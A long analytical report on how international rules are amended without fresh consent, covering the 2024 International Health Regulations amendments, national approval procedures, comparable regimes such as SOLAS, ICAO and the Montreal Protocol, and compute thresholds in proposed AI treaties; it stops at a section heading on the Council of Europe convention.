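Germany has two procedures for changes to the Regulations. Under one of them, the Bundestag, the lower house, authorised the government in 2007 to bring later amendments into force by ordinance with the consent of the Bundesrat, where the governments of the federal states sit. The federal government used this power for the 2014 change to yellow fever certificates, and again for the 2022 amendment on time limits in its *Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2024).

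The German Federal Government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024* (2025) explains why the government decided it could not adopt the 2024 package by ordinance. Parliament had authorised ordinances only for changes that were technical or not fundamental, and this package altered most of the articles. Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, therefore required an Act. The Bundesrat also had to agree, because the amendments include rules on administrative procedure that the federal states must follow.

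The bill also names four basic rights that the Regulations can restrict: physical integrity, personal liberty, the privacy of post and freedom of movement. German law requires any statute that restricts a basic right to name that right. Most of these restrictions come from older rules on examining and isolating travellers, not from the 2024 changes, but they help explain why a legislature would want to vote.

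The German Federal Ministry of Health wrote its first draft of the bill, *Gesetz zur Änderung der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)*, in late 2024, around the time the governing coalition collapsed. Germany elected a new Bundestag in February 2025. The ministry's second draft, *Gesetz zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024 der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2025), is dated 7 July. The WHO received Germany's rejection a week later, and the cabinet did not approve the bill until 16 July, according to the ministry's *Cabinet adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent it to the Bundesrat in August as especially urgent, on the ground that the deadline had already passed. The Bundestag passed it on 6 November and the Bundesrat agreed on 19 December, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024 der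 Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2025). Germany withdrew its rejection two months later.

If Germany had not rejected the amendments by July 2025, they would have bound it under international law that September without the Act its constitution requires. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* describes the Act as creating the preconditions for binding Germany internationally, which was true only because of that rejection. The government had taken more of a risk with the 2022 amendment. It sent its ordinance to the Bundesrat in March 2024, almost four months after the deadline for rejecting that amendment, so the Bundesrat could no longer have kept Germany out by objecting.

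The 2022 amendment shortened the period for refusing later amendments, and Germany treated this change as minor enough for an ordinance. The shorter period then ended before Germany could pass an Act on the later amendments.

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch constitution generally forbids the government to enter into a treaty without parliament's approval, but it allows that approval to be tacit. The government sends the text to both chambers, and if neither chamber, nor a fifth of the members of either, asks for an explicit vote within 30 days, parliament is considered to have agreed. Dutch law therefore accepts silence as consent, provided that the silence is parliament's rather than a ministry's and that a minority of members can end it.

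The Dutch government did not expect to obtain parliamentary approval for the 2024 amendments even within 18 months. In July 2026, 22 months after the notification, its rejection of them still stood. Parliamentary approval of the 2022 amendment, which changed five procedural articles, had by then been pending for more than four years. If the government had done nothing, the amendments would have bound the Netherlands in breach of its constitution.

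#### Canada

In Canada the cabinet decides whether to ratify a treaty. Under a 2008 policy, the government normally lays a treaty before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The policy is not a statute, and the House does not have to approve the treaty. In its letter of July 2025, Canada nevertheless treated rejecting the amendments as necessary to allow time for the remaining steps of its treaty process.

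Canada let the deadline for the 2022 amendment pass and sent a formal acceptance afterwards, but it rejected the 2024 package first. Canadian law does not seem to have required the change. The 2024 package was much larger and more controversial, and a government that rejects first can claim that it has not pre-empted anyone. The cabinet authorised acceptance about 20 months after the notification. If nobody had acted, the amendments would have bound Canada, apparently without breaking any domestic law.

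#### Switzerland

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member executive, consulted widely before accepting the 2024 amendments on its own authority. It wrote to the cantons on 13 November 2024, and Appenzell Innerrhoden, one of the smallest, replied on 6 February 2025. The consultation papers published by Demokratis (2025), a Swiss website, include an assessment that the changes would give the cantons no new tasks and require no cantonal legislation.

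The Federal Council decided on 20 June 2025, nine months after the notification, and the WHO received the Swiss letter on 10 July. If the Federal Council had missed the deadline, Switzerland would have been bound by all the amendments, without its reservation on disinformation. The deadline therefore put pressure on the government even though it mostly agreed with the amendments.

#### The United States

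Congress approved WHO membership in 1948 by a joint resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house. Successive presidents have treated that approval as enough for the Regulations and their amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024) explains that the executive can propose amendments without asking Congress, and that amendments then take effect unless the executive objects. It also suggests that Congress could require the executive to consult it, attach conditions to funding or pass a resolution stating its opinion.

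According to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, Republican senators objected to the amendments in May 2024 and argued that the separate Pandemic Agreement needed the Senate's approval as a treaty. Members of Congress introduced a bill in both houses to require that approval, the No WHO Pandemic Preparedness Treaty Without Senate Approval Act. Such a bill suits an agreement that the United States would have to actively join. To give the Senate the same control over amendments to the Regulations, Congress would have to order the president to reject each one until the Senate had voted.

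The Biden administration endorsed the 2024 amendments. Its successor rejected them in July 2025 without a vote in Congress, through an announcement by two cabinet secretaries that HHS published. The executive could therefore reject the amendments as easily as accept them. If neither administration had rejected them, the amendments would have bound the United States on the basis of a vote taken 77 years earlier.

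The same journal note, published two months after the notification, gave the period for American reservations as eighteen months, although by then it was ten. A reader who relied on the note would have planned to write to the WHO eight months too late, which suggests that legislators without specialist staff could easily lose track of the deadline.

#### The European Union

The EU has its own laws on much of what the Regulations cover, but it cannot be a party to the Regulations, so it has to act through its member states. In 2022 the Commission wanted to propose letting organisations like the EU join, but some member states disagreed. On 13 November 2024 the Commission proposed a decision "authorising" member states to accept the 2024 amendments. The European Parliament consented on 6 May 2025, and ministers adopted the decision on 26 May, with "authorising" changed to "inviting".

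In *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1129* (2025), EU governments, acting through the Council, asked one another to accept the amendments without reservations where they concern matters covered by common EU rules. Member states kept responsibility for their own health policy, and five still rejected the amendments after the decision. Even without the decision, members that stayed silent would have been bound by the amendments.

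### Is ten months enough?

| Decision-maker | Months from notification to decision | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: both chambers, by Act | 15 (17 until it withdrew its rejection) | bound without the Act its constitution requires |
| Netherlands: parliament, openly or tacitly | unfinished after 22 | bound without the approval its constitution requires |
| Canada: cabinet | about 20 | bound, apparently lawfully |
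| Switzerland: Federal Council, after consultation | 9 | bound, without its reservation |
| United States: the administration | 10 | bound without a new vote in Congress |
| European Union: ministers, with the European Parliament's consent | 8 | members bound all the same |

Of the five countries, only Switzerland and the United States reached a national decision within ten months, and in both the executive decided alone. Canada's executive also decides alone but took twice as long, so a cabinet procedure does not guarantee speed. The five were chosen for their variety and are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how long the other 192 parties would need.

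The German dates suggest that parliamentary debate was not the slowest part of the process. The bill took five months to go from the cabinet's decision to the Bundesrat's vote, including the summer break. If the government had sent its first draft to parliament in the autumn of 2024, the bill could have passed well before the deadline. But the coalition fell and the new government had to start again. With four-year terms, a ten-month window would include a national election in about one country in five. A fair number of the 197 parties will therefore miss such a deadline each time, even if a well-prepared parliament can meet it in a year without political disruption.

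Under the old 18-month period, Germany could have finished its procedure with 24 days to spare and would not have needed to reject anything, but the Canadian procedure would have overrun, as the Dutch one did. A state with slow procedures and a strict constitution needs a way to suspend the deadline, however long the period is.

### Rejecting first and approving later

States can avoid being bound before their parliaments vote by rejecting the amendment and promising to withdraw the rejection after the vote. Seven governments did this in 2025. The process closely resembles ratification, and for these states the opt-out works as an opt-in. Germany joined the consensus in Geneva, put the text to both chambers, passed an Act and notified the Director-General, and the amendments bound it from the day of notification.

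The device has some advantages over a treaty that needs ratification. The amendment does not have to wait for a minimum number of approvals, so Germany's delay did not hold up other states. Meanwhile, Germany stayed under the older Regulations and still had to report outbreaks. A state that has not yet ratified a new treaty may have no duties under it, except not to defeat its purpose if it has signed.

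It also has a weakness that ratification lacks, because it works only if the executive writes in time. A parliament cannot send the letter itself. If a ministry forgets, or quietly prefers to be bound, members may learn of the amendment when it is too late to refuse it, even if the constitution requires their approval. They can then vote only on whether to carry out a duty the country already has.

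A national legislature could deal with this by ordering the government to reject every amendment that parliament has not approved by, say, the ninth month. Members who favoured speed could combine this with something like Germany's 2007 Act, which lets the government accept technical changes without a new vote. Parliament would then decide in advance what counts as technical, a distinction the Regulations do not make. Under the Regulations, a new form of yellow fever certificate and a new financial mechanism go through the same procedure with the same deadline.

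Widespread provisional rejection would defeat much of the purpose of an opt-out, since amendments would quickly bind only states whose executives can act alone or whose parliaments do not notice. This has not happened so far, but the seven include Brazil, Canada and Germany. Provisional rejection also has some political downside, because a government that supports an amendment appears on the WHO's list next to governments that oppose it, and readers can tell them apart only by reading the letters.

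### What defaults do to states' choices

*Treaty Options* (Galbraith 2013) compared how states behaved when treaties presented choices, such as reservations and optional clauses, as something to opt into or as something to opt out of. Galbraith concluded that the framing "matters powerfully", in ways that behavioural economics predicts but rational choice theory does not. If governments weighed every rule on its merits, it should hardly matter whether they had to write a letter to accept it or to refuse it, because writing the letter takes little effort compared with meeting the obligation.

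The UN Convention against Torture (1984) has both an opt-out and an opt-in clause. A state that joins is open to confidential inquiries into systematic torture unless it opts out when joining, but individuals can complain about it to the UN committee only if it opts in. More than 150 of about 175 parties are open to inquiries, and about 70 accept complaints. The defaults may not explain the whole gap, because the two procedures differ and some governments may object more to complaints.

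The main difficulty with evidence of this kind is that negotiators don't assign opt-in and opt-out clauses at random. They are likely to make a clause opt-in when they expect resistance to it, so low acceptance may partly reflect that resistance rather than the wording. Opinio Juris (2015), a blog on international law, called the study excellent and described it as quantitative work on flexibility in human rights treaties, where the two types of clause had significantly different effects on what states later chose. Hyvarinen, in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, found the study convincing and thought it showed that legal form often matters more than substance, but doubted that all the findings would apply to climate talks.

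Findings about defaults in optional treaty clauses may not carry over fully to health amendments. A state that faces an optional clause has already decided to join the treaty, and its lawyers are reading the text. An amendment to the Regulations arrives years after the state decided to join. If defaults are powerful because of inattention, their effect should be larger for amendments than for clauses in a treaty that a government is about to ratify. But governments that negotiated an amendment for two years have had more warning than someone filling in a form.

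The 2024 amendments, which apply to every state that does not reject them in time, covered 184 of 197 parties in 2026, according to WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a slide presentation. The constitutional amendment on the Arabic text is far less controversial, but each member has to accept it actively, and only 112 of 194 have done so. This comparison exaggerates the effect of counting silence as consent, because an acceptance of the Arabic amendment achieves nothing until two-thirds of members have accepted. A busy ministry therefore has little reason to accept early, whereas a state that comes under the 2024 amendments has rights and duties at once.

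Defaults also seem to hold after a rejection. Once a government has provisionally rejected an amendment, it remains unbound by that amendment unless it acts. That may help to explain why so few of the seven have withdrawn their rejections, though some may only be waiting for time in a crowded parliamentary timetable. The Netherlands, for example, has no deadline for withdrawing its rejection of the 2022 amendment.

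## How do other international regimes update their rules without new ratification?

The treaties on civil aviation, ship safety, the ozone layer, chemical weapons and whaling all have detailed rules that can change without new ratification. A government can opt out of a change to the aviation, shipping or whaling rules, but a change to the ozone or chemical weapons rules binds every party, including any that voted against it. All five treaties require ratification or some other express acceptance for changes to their main articles, whereas the International Health Regulations use one opt-out procedure for every article.

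| Treaty | Who adopts a change, and by what majority | Default | Period | Can one state escape? | What the procedure can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944) | Council of 36 states, two-thirds | takes effect unless a majority of all parties disapprove | three months, or longer if the Council chooses | yes, by notifying a difference, except over the high seas | the annexes |
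| Whaling Convention (1946) | Whaling Commission, three-quarters of those voting | binds every party that does not object | 90 days, longer once anyone objects | yes | the Schedule of hunting rules |
| Ship safety convention, SOLAS (1974) | parties meeting in a committee, two-thirds of those voting | takes effect unless over a third of parties, or states with half the world's tonnage, object | one to two years, then six months | yes, by objecting in time | the annex, except its first chapter |
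| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | all parties, by consensus or, failing that, two-thirds | binds every party | six months | no | cuts in chemicals already listed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Executive Council of 41 states, two-thirds; all parties decide if anyone objects | binds every party | 90 days to object, then 180 days | no | technical points in the annexes, and the lists of chemicals |
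| International Health Regulations (2005) | Assembly, simple majority | binds every party that does not reject | ten months, then two | yes | every article |

### Ship safety: from express to tacit acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which covers matters such as fire protection, lifeboats and radio. The 1960 version came into force in May 1965. That November, 90 people died when the cruise ship *Yarmouth Castle* burned. Governments adopted stricter fire rules for passenger ships in 1966, then five more sets of amendments in 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. None of the six received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

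Under the 1960 convention, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had expressly accepted it. It then bound every party except those that had declared beforehand that they did not accept it, according to the text reprinted by the legal database i-law. The convention therefore already treated silence as consent, but only for the last third of the parties. The number of acceptances required also rose as more states joined, whereas a convention enters into force after a fixed number of ratifications. IMO notes that amending a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force.

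Opposition to the content can't explain much of the failure to accept the amendments, because a 1974 conference in London put all six sets into a new convention, which governments ratified. Some may have ignored the 1973 amendments because they expected a replacement, but governments had eight years to accept the fire rules of 1966.

The 1974 SOLAS convention reversed the default for most of its annex, so that amendments are accepted unless enough parties object. An amendment counts as accepted two years after IMO notifies the parties, or sooner if the committee that adopts it chooses, though never in less than one year. It fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for everyone except the objectors, so the shortest ordinary route takes 18 months. Parties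 can therefore block an amendment together or opt out individually. A government can also delay applying an amendment for up to a year if it tells IMO before the amendment takes effect.

Few governments need to take part in adopting an amendment. At least a third of the parties must be present at the vote, according to i-law's text of the convention, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt the amendment. With about 170 parties, 57 could hold a valid vote and 38 votes would be enough. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where many foreign owners register their ships, together have more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage and would need only one or two partners to block an amendment.

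The new procedure could not start until the new convention had been ratified, which took until 25 May 1980. The 1966 fire rules therefore became binding under the treaty more than 13 years after governments agreed on them, although some countries had already applied them under their own laws.

| SOLAS amendments | Adopted | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets to the 1960 convention | 1966 to 1973 | never as amendments; May 1980 as part of the new convention | at least 78 |
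| First set under the 1974 convention | November 1981 | September 1984 | 33 |
| Car ferries, after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized | April 1988 | October 1989 | 18 |
| Security, after the attacks of September 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | 19 |
| Construction and other technical changes | May 2016 | January 2020 | 43 |
| Construction and radio | May 2018 | January 2020 | 19 |

IMO puts the usual time from adoption to entry into force at 18 to 24 months. The 43 months in the table are longer because IMO's members now bundle most SOLAS changes into a four-year cycle to spare shipowners frequent new start dates, not because the procedure has slowed down. i-law's list of amendments shows that four sets adopted between May 2016 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020. The committee can pick the date when it adopts the text, as it did in a resolution on life-saving equipment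 reprinted by the UK Government (2020). The shipowners' association BIMCO values this certainty as much as the speed. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) contrasts it with new conventions, whose start depends on when enough states with enough tonnage ratify.

Governments rarely object formally to SOLAS amendments, and no amendment seems to have drawn enough objections to fail. Governments settle most disputes before the vote. Objecting also gives a shipping nation only limited relief, since its ships still call at ports in states that have accepted the rule, where inspectors may expect the new equipment.

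### Aviation: a difference that states should report, and often don't

The Chicago Convention has 19 annexes on subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and airport design. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, keeps them up to date. Its Council can adopt a change with 24 votes, and no other procedure in the table lets so few governments make a rule for so many. The change takes effect unless a majority of the 193 members disapprove, which seems never to have happened.

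Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds a standard "impracticable", or thinks it necessary to do something else, can depart from it by telling ICAO how its own practice differs. The convention asks for notice within 60 days when a standard is amended, but it sets no date after which a state loses the right to differ. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, a late rejection has no effect. In a letter to states, ICAO describes its standards as having "conditional binding force", because they bind a state only as far as it has not notified a difference.

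States' freedom to depart from ICAO standards has limits. The ICAO rules apply without exception over the high seas. Other countries also need not recognise an aircraft's or a pilot's certificate if the issuing state's requirements are below the ICAO minimum, so a large difference could ground an airline's international flights. ICAO considers its standards necessary for safety or regularity. It considers its recommended practices desirable, and states need not report differences from them.

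Nearly all states have used the reporting system. By June 2024, 188 had notified differences electronically, according to the slides for ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). But the system also accepts declarations of compliance, so the figure doesn't show how many states depart from the rules, or how far.

ICAO's auditors have looked at whether states know where their rules differ from its standards. ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) reports that more than 70% of states had no effective system for finding and notifying their differences. In a later ICAO progress report (2025), a smaller share, though still more than 40%, had deficiencies in identifying differences to notify, but the question may not be quite the same. More than 80% had deficiencies in identifying the significant differences, which a state must publish in its official handbook for pilots.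 On airworthiness, 43% of states met the requirement, an improvement.

ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper by its Council, explains why some states failed to report how their rules differed from ICAO's. Most of them had no procedure for comparing the two. ICAO had also amended the annexes so often over the previous five years that many states could not keep up, and those that worked in other languages had to translate the changes first. In some instances, ICAO took an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable to publish the differences that states had reported, which the paper says may have discouraged governments from reporting promptly. The paper proposed a resolution under which no annex would change more than once a calendar year.

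These audits show that much of the silence in aviation comes from governments that have not compared the new standard with their own rules. The letters about the 2024 health amendments leave open whether silent governments agreed to them or did not review them. Health ministries may do better or worse, but the aviation authorities that skipped this comparison had permanent technical staff, a standard form and a UN agency checking on them.

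### Ozone and chemical weapons: change without an opt-out

In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. It also allowed the parties to make "adjustments" to the size and timing of such cuts in response to new scientific assessments. An adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, unless the parties choose another date. A government that objects can only try to stop it at the meeting or leave the Protocol, which takes a year's notice and is possible only after four years under the controls.

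The parties soon used this power. In June 1990 they replaced the required halving of CFC use with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in November 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. States that had ratified only the halving were bound by these changes without ratifying anything new.

New chemicals need a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The June 1990 meeting in London used both routes. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, after about eight months. The amendment, which added substances such as carbon tetrachloride, took effect in August 1992, after 25 months. In 2016 the parties again used an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but don't harm the ozone layer.

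Several features probably make the lack of an opt-out tolerable. Each government has already accepted controls on the chemical concerned, and adjusting them by vote requires separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so neither group can outvote the other. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so it is unclear what would happen if a large producer lost a vote and had no legal way to refuse.

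The Chemical Weapons Convention also binds all its parties to changes in its annexes, but any one of them can delay a change by objecting. The Executive Council recommends a change, and if no party objects within 90 days, it counts as approved. A single objection sends it to the Conference of all the parties, which can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus, binding the objecting state too.

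Parties have used the procedure only a few times. The best-known change followed the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent that the convention's lists did not name. Because of an objection, the first proposal went to the Conference, which agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks and some related chemicals. The new lists became binding on all parties in June 2020.

States cannot use this procedure to change the convention's rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand at short notice at any site in another, or some of its rules on confidential information. Changing those rules requires a full amendment, which a single negative vote defeats and which every state that voted for it must then ratify.

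### Whaling and fishing: when the objectors are the ones that matter

The whaling treaty's Schedule sets seasons, closed areas and catch limits. If a government objects to a change within 90 days, the change is delayed for everyone, and other governments get at least another 90 days to object. This extension protects whaling nations from being held to a catch limit while a rival hunts freely, but it also encourages more objections after the first.

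In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Japan later withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection, so the treaty still allows it to hunt commercially. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and still kills several hundred minke whales a year. Iceland had not objected in time, but it gained an opt-out by leaving in 1992 and rejoining in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, which the Commission accepted by a narrow vote.

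The ban still ended most commercial whaling, but it never bound Norway, and it bound Japan only because of American pressure. In a fishing dispute, an objection made a catch limit completely ineffective. For 1995 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, which shares out catches off Canada's east coast, set a limit of 27,000 tonnes of Greenland halibut and gave the European Union 3,400 tonnes. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Together with Canada's share of 16,300 tonnes, that exceeded the limit for all members. In March Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas, and a month later the two sides negotiated a larger share for the EU.

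Opt-outs do the most damage to rules like these, which ration something that all the parties share. A country that refuses a fishing quota takes fish from the states that accepted theirs and gives them less reason to comply, whereas a country that refuses a rule on lifeboats mostly endangers its own crews.

### Have these bodies gained powers through fast amendment?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has gained power over states through tacit acceptance. Its 1978 convention on seafarers' training left each government to judge its own colleges and examiners. Amendments adopted in 1995 required governments to send information to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, which decides whether a country meets the standard. The amendments entered into force by tacit acceptance on 1 February 1997, and IMO counts the authority to vet national systems among their most important changes. They created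 this authority in an annex and left the convention's articles unchanged. IMO's power is still limited because it cannot enforce its conventions and relies on governments to act on the committee's findings.

The December 2002 security amendments extended SOLAS, a convention on ship safety, to the security of ports, including fences and guards on land. They required governments to assess the security of their ports and approve port security plans. They changed only the convention's annex and took effect less than 19 months after adoption.

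Elsewhere, regimes mostly gained new powers by other routes. When whaling nations wanted international inspection in the 1950s, they first had to add "methods of inspection" to the subjects the Schedule could cover. This required a protocol, signed in 1956, which every party had to ratify before it took effect in 1959. The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries came through the London amendment, which also needed ratification, but the parties started an interim fund in January 1991 by an ordinary decision without waiting for it.

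ICAO also gained its power to audit members outside the annexes. The safety audits began in 1999 and, according to ICAO, created its monitoring function. Each state signs a memorandum agreeing to them. Dominica, for example, joined ICAO in April 2019 and signed in February 2020. States can still delay audits, and they asked to postpone about 30% of the security audits planned for 2022 to 2024. If a state delays repeatedly, ICAO's manual now allows it to issue a mandatory request for information and then possibly declare a safety concern, so declining an audit now has more serious consequences without any treaty change.

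The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took its largest recent step by a vote. In June 2018 its Conference decided by 82 votes to 24 that staff should identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Previously they had established only whether someone had used them. Russia argued that this required an amendment, which it could have blocked alone because one negative vote defeats an amendment. The strict amendment rule did not prevent the expansion, and it may have given the majority a reason to treat the change as a matter of interpretation.

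Governments notice attempts to add a large new power through an annex. In April 2025 IMO's members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework for shipping as an amendment to the air pollution annex of MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships. The framework would set a fuel standard and charge ships that emit too much. BIMCO reports that several governments thought the charge, and the fund it would pay into, went beyond the scope of the convention. IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could include both in MARPOL if they so decided.

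Amendments to MARPOL's annexes normally take effect by tacit acceptance, at the earliest 16 months after adoption, but the committee may instead require express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties that together have half the world's shipping tonnage. In October 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia, which opposed the Net Zero Framework for shipping emissions, proposed requiring express acceptance for it, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. The framework's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance, so the change would have delayed it by years and perhaps blocked it for good. The committee never voted on the proposal, because it first voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year, as CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* records.

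In the talks before the committee met in November 2026, several delegations still argued that mandatory contributions fell outside the annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The meeting closed on 4 December without a vote on adoption, and governments will negotiate a new legal text in April 2027, aiming to bring it into force in 2029 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). The outline they agreed is weaker than the 2025 draft, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

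An opt-out would not have satisfied the opponents, because other states' ports could still have enforced the rules on their ships. So they fought the framework at adoption, which required two-thirds of the votes. The seafarers' training and port security amendments met far less resistance, probably because they did not send money to an international fund.

MARPOL also lets a party notify IMO, before an annex amendment takes effect, that it must first give its express approval. The amendment then takes effect for the other parties but does not bind that state until it approves, and the state does not have to object. This procedure would suit the seven governments that rejected the 2024 health amendments only because their parliaments had not finished considering them.

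### Does ratification always protect the main text?

Changes to the core text of the five treaties still need explicit acceptance by states, which can take years. In May 1984, eight months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, ICAO's Assembly adopted Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, under which states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Probably few governments opposed the principle, but the article took more than 14 years to come into force. According to a note in ICAO's edition of the convention, it did so in October 1998, and only for the states that had ratified it. SOLAS likewise requires two-thirds of the parties to accept any change to its articles or to the first chapter of its annex, which covers surveys and certificates.

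The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic is a counterexample, because any of its articles can be amended by tacit acceptance. An amendment counts as accepted if fewer than a third of the parties reject it or ask for a conference within 12 months, and six months later it binds every party that did neither. In July 2022 a new Article 34 bis took effect this way. The convention had always required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and the new article treats an automated driving system as meeting that requirement if it complies with technical regulations and national law. This changed a basic premise of the treaty, but it gave governments more freedom instead of a new duty, so they risked less by not objecting.

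The Regulations are also less unusual than the contrast suggests because they relate to the WHO Constitution much as the annexes relate to the Chicago Convention. The WHO, too, has a slow procedure for amending its founding treaty and a fast one for the rules made under it. But the WHO's fast procedure covers more. The 2024 amendments used it to create a committee of states and a financial mechanism, whereas the ozone regime used ratification to make its fund part of the treaty.

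The Regulations also contain their own amendment procedure, so governments can change the deadlines for refusing amendments by tacit acceptance, as they did in 2022. In the other five treaties, the rules on fast amendment are in the main articles. IMO's committee cannot cut the acceptance period for SOLAS amendments below one year, and the Whaling Commission cannot shorten the 90-day objection period, unless governments expressly agree to change the relevant convention.

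## Which AI laws and treaty proposals allow updating without fresh consent?

No known AI treaty lets an amendment bind a state that stays silent, as the International Health Regulations do. The closest provision in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change a compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object in time. Several researchers have drafted agreements to limit advanced AI, most of which would let a small council or its staff change the technical limits for everyone.

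### What governments have agreed by December 2026

Most of what governments have agreed on AI is not binding. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has 91 signatories, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a system for sharing information and early warnings, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites a Canadian government statement. The signers can update the text at any time because it creates no legal duties. The United States and China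 announced a dialogue on AI in September, but it has not produced a treaty.

The UN may try to go further. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to write "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). Neither can make binding rules. American companies have so far preferred to regulate themselves, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the agreement their executives signed with President Trump in September as self-regulation.

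China has sponsored a different kind of binding agreement, the founding treaty of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). It is unclear whether amendments can bind members that have not accepted them, or whether the organisation can make rules for its members at all.

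### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Regulators often identify advanced AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. They would rather regulate by what a model can do, but they use computation because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities.

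Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the race to build superhuman AI, use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also put every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (a standard AI chip from Nvidia) under monitoring, and they calculate that a cluster of exactly 16 would take about two years to reach the limit. If the trend continued, a developer could match the abilities of a model at the original limit with much less:

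| Years after the limit is set | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

To keep the same ability out of reach, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. The 2024 health amendments took almost 16 months from adoption to entry into force. A compute limit that was right at adoption would be more than four times too high after the same delay, even without counting negotiations.

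Governments could avoid some of this by writing a falling limit into the treaty from the start, much as the ozone treaty set dates for cutting CFCs. But progress is uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The yearly estimate is also old, from a study published in March 2024, and the drafters expect progress to speed up when AI automates AI research. They therefore also want to restrict research on better training methods, which would slow the fall in required computation if it worked.

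A law meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise its compute threshold as training budgets grow and more developers pass it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty puts the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. A law meant to cover every model above a certain ability has to lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁵ misses it while catching some older and weaker models. Whether to raise or lower the threshold is therefore a political choice, and a procedure for changing it quickly can also be used to weaken the rule.

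### The Council of Europe's convention: every party must accept

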